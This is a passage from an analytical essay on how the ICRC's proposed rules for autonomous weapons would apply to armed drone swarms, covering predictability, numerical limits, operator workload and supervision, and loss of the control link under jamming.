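A swarm may also show emergent behaviour, in which case the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable AWS might cover it. In October 2025 the ICRC gave as likely examples AWS that incorporate machine learning, "along with certain swarm technologies", but did not say which ones. This wording lists swarms separately from machine learning, whereas the same paper's finding that some swarms are probably already unlawful concerned only systems based on machine learning.

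There are good reasons for the proposed ban to include swarms with emergent behaviour. Tests of one drone reveal little about how 40 will behave together, because the drones in any of the 780 possible pairs may influence each other, and the group changes whenever a drone strikes, fails or loses contact. Engineers can simulate thousands of missions to estimate the range of outcomes, but the estimate holds only for conditions they anticipated, and an enemy has an incentive to create others. The ban would also require that people can explain the effects as well as predict them, and after a wrong strike, investigators may be unable to establish why the swarm sent a drone to that vehicle.

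However, the ban concerns a weapon's effects, and emergent behaviour need not make those unpredictable. Nobody has to know which drone will hit which tank if everything that fits the target profile inside the boundary is lawful to attack. Gunners likewise know the spread of their shells, but not exactly where each one will land. The ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty", and Boulanin and colleagues accept that complete predictability is technically impossible. Even if a swarm moves unpredictably, its effects are bounded if it cannot leave its area, operate for more than its allotted hour or strike more than 40 times.

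The defence works only if the interaction among the drones cannot change what they attack or how heavily. If they only coordinate routes and divide up targets, each drone can enforce the boundary, the time limit and the target profile on its own. Even then, ten drones might converge on one tank and cause a bigger explosion than the user had assumed, so the user would need to limit the number of drones per target. But if a drone accepts a weaker match to the target profile because nearby drones have reported similar objects, one false detection could set off others, and the user could not state at launch what the swarm would treat as a target.

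Under the ICRC's wording, a swarm of that last sort would probably be banned. A swarm that only coordinates its movements and divides up targets might not be banned if its developers had tested it as a group. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to keep a requirement to test autonomous weapon systems in realistic and variable environments. For a swarm, this should mean tests at full size, with jamming, decoys and lost drones.

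### Whether to set numerical caps

Neither Boulanin and colleagues in 2020 nor the ICRC in 2021 set a maximum duration, area or number of strikes, and the ICRC did not add one in its October 2025 paper.

Engineers can program a fixed number, soldiers can remember it and investigators can check it afterwards, while soldiers tend to interpret a phrase such as "no longer than necessary" more loosely during a battle. States have agreed on numbers before. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions from its ban if they meet further conditions, including that each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. The ICRC cites both treaties among its lessons for regulating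 AWS, though it does not propose adopting their numbers.

Boulanin and colleagues warn that it may be difficult, "and perhaps counterproductive", to specify the criteria for human control in technical detail, and that the duration and area IHL permits depend on the weapon and its location. The invented figures support them. One square kilometre for five minutes looked very safe at a rate of 0.02 matching vehicles per hour, but on a busy street with a rate of 60, about five would appear in the same area and time. A single cap would be either needlessly strict on the high seas or too loose to protect anyone on the street. Commanders might also come to treat the cap as an allowance.

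US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as reissued in January 2023, instead required autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If they could not, they had to end the engagement or seek further operator input. The 2012 version had mentioned the timeframe but not the area. The 2023 clause contained no figures and did not mention the number of strikes.

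By that standard, a one-hour operation over 100 square kilometres is acceptable if the commander intended it. The ICRC asks whether the user could judge at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, and a commander can fail that test even if the operation goes as planned.

A treaty that sets no universal limits could still require the user to set and record a maximum duration, area and number of strikes before each activation, and to justify them by the circumstances. The operator of the 40 drones would then have to explain why the task needs an hour and 100 square kilometres. If 15 minutes and 10 square kilometres were enough, the chance that a matching civilian vehicle appears would fall from 86 percent to about 5 percent, at the invented rate of 0.02 vehicles per square kilometre per hour.

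## Human supervision when one operator directs many drones

The limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes depend on decisions people make before the drones start searching. Supervision lets a person correct those decisions afterwards, for example when a bus enters a valley that was empty at launch. How much one person can correct depends on how many drones that person has to watch and how quickly the drones find targets.

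### What the ICRC asks for

In 2021 the ICRC asked for effective supervision and for timely intervention and deactivation. In October 2025 it tied these requirements to the existing duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It wants developers to build autonomous weapons so that the user can monitor the circumstances, intervene and switch the weapon off in time. If an armed force owns several such weapons, the rule of precautions may require it to choose one that allows rapid intervention.

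The October 2025 paper recommends that new rules ensure the ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate, but only "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this is not feasible, under its proposal, the AWS must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralize itself. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to keep the measures for human judgement and control already in the expert group's draft report, but did not propose adding a clause on supervision.

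Deactivation is the easiest of these requirements to meet with a swarm, because a single command can switch off 40 drones as easily as one. A swarm with a working off switch could still lack effective supervision, because to stop one wrong strike and let the other 39 drones carry on, the operator has to notice which drone is about to make it.

Boulanin and colleagues say that supervision needs constant situational awareness and enough time to intervene. Awareness depends partly on whether the operator sees the target and its surroundings, for instance on video, or only a symbol on a screen. Nobody can study 40 video feeds at once, so a swarm's operator will mostly see symbols. The time available depends partly on the delay between a command and its execution, which can range from milliseconds to minutes.

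### From choosing every target to a veto

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a person may deliberate about targets, building on a scheme by Daniele Amoroso and colleagues:

1. The person deliberates about a target before starting any use of force.
2. The weapon presents a list of targets, and the person chooses which to attack.
3. The weapon selects a target, and the person must approve the strike.
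4. The weapon selects and attacks the target, and the person can only veto the strike or cancel the attack.

A weapon of the first type is remote-controlled, and one of the fourth type is an AWS. A weapon that works from a list or waits for approval is remote-controlled only if the person deliberates about each target instead of automatically approving the machine's choice.

This makes the classification depend on staffing as well as software. The same swarm, with the same approval button, could count as remote-controlled in a quiet period and as an autonomous weapon system during an enemy breakthrough, when its operator approves whatever target appears. A treaty modelled on the ICRC's position would then limit the swarm's targets and the situations in which it could be used.

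Boulanin and colleagues give no test for whether an operator is rubber-stamping requests. An approval rate of 100 percent proves little, since every target may really have been a tank. A better test would mix known false targets into exercises at a realistic pace and count how many the operator approves. The time spent on each request would also be useful evidence.

### The time available for 40 approvals

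The operator has 90 seconds for each request if the 40 drones request approval at even intervals over the hour, but only three seconds if all the requests fall within two minutes. The second case is plausible because military vehicles often travel in columns, and the drones may find a whole column at once.

Even when requests arrive 90 seconds apart on average, they can overlap. Suppose, as an invented figure, that an operator needs 30 seconds to examine a target and its surroundings properly. If the requests arrive at random over the hour, there is a 28 percent chance that the next one comes in before the operator has finished with the current one (1 − e^(−30/90)). In the two-minute rush, the operator could judge only four targets properly before the last request arrived. Working through all 40 would take 20 minutes, and the last vehicle would have waited about 18 minutes for a decision.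 At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be 12 kilometres away by then, perhaps in a village.

If each strike needs the operator's approval, the drones hold fire on targets the operator does not get to, and some of those targets escape, whereas if the operator has only a veto, the drones strike them. A veto may also leave very little time to review each target. If a drone hits its target ten seconds after reporting it and a command takes two seconds to arrive, the operator has eight seconds to spot a mistake, and several drones may be diving during those same eight seconds.

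An approval requirement is therefore much safer for civilians, provided the operator is willing to let targets go. An operator who lets half a tank column escape because there was no time to examine it has followed the procedure, but may face strong pressure from commanders to approve strikes faster next time.

### Over-trust, under-trust and lost awareness

More time would not solve every problem, because people are poor at supervising machines that usually work. Boulanin and colleagues describe three ways this supervision fails.

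Over-trust, or automation bias, is the tendency to assume that the system is right. Operators pay less attention to a system when they believe it is reliable, and the risk is high when they multitask or control several systems at once. More accurate software can therefore make supervision worse. In the earlier truck example, the more accurate software would report a false target only about once in 50 operations. With 30 correct reports in each operation, the operator would have seen about 1,500 by then, and would need unusual discipline to examine the next report as carefully as the first.

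Under-trust typically arises with systems known for false alarms or confusing displays. Operators ignore correct information or override the system without good reason. Boulanin and colleagues cite as an example the USS Vincennes, a US Navy warship with the Aegis air-defence system, which destroyed the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The less accurate software in the truck example, which produced four false reports among 34, might well cause such distrust. An operator who has caught three mistakes may stop believing the display, even when it correctly marks something as civilian.

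The remaining failure occurs when a supervisor who has been idle cannot regain awareness in time once a crisis begins. Boulanin and colleagues attribute to this problem two incidents in Iraq in 2003 in which the US Patriot air-defence system fired on friendly forces. They quote John Hawley, a specialist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who reported that the commander in charge asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator supervising drones over a desert could likewise see empty sand for 58 minutes and then receive 40 requests in two minutes.

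Displays that show how certain the software is about each target can partly remedy this, as can training that teaches operators when to doubt the software. People also supervise better when they have something to do, such as searching for objects themselves. Boulanin and colleagues therefore conclude that keeping people in direct control of targeting might be preferable, except where human reactions are too slow, as in defence against incoming missiles.

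### A formula that asks for 81 people

Boulanin and colleagues doubt that one person can effectively monitor an AWS's targeting, its surroundings and its technical state. They cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

In the formula Nh = Nv + Np + 1, Nh is the number of humans, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads, and the extra person is a safety officer. Forty drones with one payload each would need 40 + 40 + 1 = 81 people. If each drone's camera and warhead count as separate payloads, the total rises to 121.

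The formula comes from a chapter on the safe human–robot ratio in a 2010 book about robots in military operations. Boulanin and colleagues introduce it as a lesson from past use of AWS and unarmed robots. It fits a machine that one person steers while another works the camera. In a swarm, software does most of the steering and keeps the drones from colliding, so one person per vehicle looks excessive. Without the vehicle term, the formula would give 41 people for 40 single-payload drones. If the whole swarm counted as one vehicle with one payload, it would give three. The result can range from three to 121, so the formula cannot be used to determine how many people a swarm needs.

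Murphy and Burke's reasoning is more useful than the number. They want several people with clearly defined roles, such as watching targets, surroundings or the machines. A swarm's crew could divide the work this way without assigning a person to each drone. Murphy and Burke also recognize that too large a crew coordinates inefficiently and exposes more people to danger.

Boulanin and colleagues do not make the formula a legal requirement. They do not specify how many users should supervise an AWS or in what roles, and insist only that the division of roles should strengthen control rather than weaken it. They also warn that spreading control over many people may reduce each person's sense of moral responsibility. Eighty-one people could watch a swarm closely without any of them feeling responsible for a particular strike.

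### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence against such a large crew comes from OFFSET, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that tested robot swarms at army training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

Researchers studied two commanders during the last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days of data collection, the team had between 81 and 93 real drones and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. In virtual reality, the commander saw a model of the town with symbols for the robots and gave orders to groups of them, for instance to survey a building. Software could then choose suitable robots near the building, and the robots planned their own routes.

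Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. An algorithm used these data to estimate overall workload every five seconds. It classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the communication network was failing. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

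A second system took part in the same exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation (2023)* describes its design, in which a single operator commands more than 150 vehicles.

The trials by Adams and colleagues make it hard to argue that 100 robots need 100 pilots. The 3.2 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for hours every week. The virtual-reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task, even though they expected vision to be a main source of strain. The noise meter also failed repeatedly.

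Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the software that passed on orders, and one designated which plans and orders the commander should issue. The ratio of one commander to about 100 robots is accurate, but it leaves out these other people.

One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose robots and orders had to name individual machines. In one such case, the commander had to pick simulated drones out of a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The workload was manageable when commanders gave orders to groups, but it rose when they had to make individual choices with serious consequences, as they would if they had to approve strikes one by one.

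### What the trials did not test

OFFSET did not test judgements about lawful force. DARPA put up coded tags to represent hostile fighters, non-combatants and valuable targets. A robot's camera read the tag, and the software matched it to a meaning in a table. The robots could therefore look up the answer to the hardest question in a real attack, whether a person or object is a lawful target. "Neutralizing" an opponent meant exchanging a Bluetooth signal. As described, the exercise did not require the commander to interpret an ambiguous surrender or decide whether expected civilian deaths would be excessive.

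The evidence on workload and the ICRC's demand for supervision are thus about different tasks. A commander who orders a group to search a block chooses only the area. If armed robots then attacked whatever matched a profile there, nobody would have chosen the specific targets, and the swarm would be an AWS even if the commander's workload was low. Group command makes a large swarm manageable by removing the individual decisions that would keep it under remote control.

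More recent research does not give a safe number of drones per operator either. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. Accuracy fell when the swarm was at least eight drones larger than in the previous clip. When the swarm shrank by two, workload tended to stay higher than in trials where the size had not changed.

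A swarm of self-destroying drones shrinks with every strike, but this may ease its operator's workload less than one would expect. An operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's ten drones may also make more mistakes. These inferences are tentative because they come from a simple task that lay people did online. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring of this kind, and that real operators would spend more time giving orders and dealing with new problems. They consider it impractical to define a universal manageable swarm size because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

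Adding a second operator may help. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders divided the area between them. Researchers measured the workload of one, and it averaged lower than in any of that commander's earlier shifts at the site. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single shift with many technical failures. For the 40 drones, four operators with ten drones each would have 12 seconds per approval instead of three seconds during the two-minute rush, which is still short but enough time to recognize a bus.

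### When jamming cuts the link

Human supervision requires an operator who can communicate with the drones. The OFFSET commanders sometimes could not, even without an enemy. On 17 November 2021, one commander launched a mission at 13:31, but the display received no data from the robots. Drones of an older model began to fall out of the sky almost at once. The commander could not issue orders until the data returned, and began trying to recall that model at 13:37. An armed swarm could carry out all of its strikes in those six minutes.

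An enemy will try to cause such failures. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to plan for jamming that makes both approval and veto impossible. If the drones are set to stop attacking when jammed, an enemy can defeat the whole swarm without shooting any of them down. If they are set to carry on, jamming turns a supervised AWS into an unsupervised one, and turns a swarm that needed approval for each target into an AWS.

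Fail-safe rules can set in advance what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. Boulanin and colleagues describe mechanisms that make a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set area if it malfunctions or leaves its boundaries in space or time. A jammed drone may still work and stay within those boundaries, so the user would need a separate rule for a lost link. For example, developers could make permission to strike expire every minute unless the operator's station renews it. This rule would also cover partial jamming, in which an order to deactivate reaches only 25 of 40 drones. Drones that can still exchange signals might pass the order on, but operators should not rely on that under heavy jamming.

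The ICRC's self-destruction fallback does not clearly require drones to stop when they lose contact. Under the October 2025 paper, an AWS without the means for timely intervention must also have a backup feature that stops it working as an AWS once it no longer serves the military purpose of its launch. A jammed drone launched to attack tanks still serves that purpose while it searches for them. The phrase "maximum extent feasible" also leaves a gap, because a commander who expects jamming might argue that supervision was never feasible. The ICRC limits this argument by stating that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, and that choosing an AWS does not excuse the user from precautions that another weapon would have allowed.

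How well tighter limits can make up for a lost link depends on what the operator would have used the link for. Boulanin and colleagues accept that AWS aimed at objects might operate without supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the controls on the weapon and its surroundings make the user certain enough that no protected people or objects are at risk. The swarm searching an uninhabited desert for military radars could meet that condition. Shutting down soon after losing contact would further reduce the danger, since less can change in five minutes than in 50.

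On the road with civilian trucks, the operator's main task would be to notice trucks that the software had misidentified. Limits on the mission's duration or area cannot replace this check. A shorter mission would reduce the number of mistakes, but without the operator, nobody would catch the rest. Likewise, if a soldier surrendered after the link to the operator was lost, nobody would be able to notice and stop the attack.

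People can still control which targets are attacked despite jamming if they choose the targets before the drones lose contact. Drones that can attack only the vehicles an operator has marked for them remain remote-controlled weapons after the link fails, provided that they abort if they lose track of their vehicle. This method requires someone to find all 40 vehicles before contact is lost.
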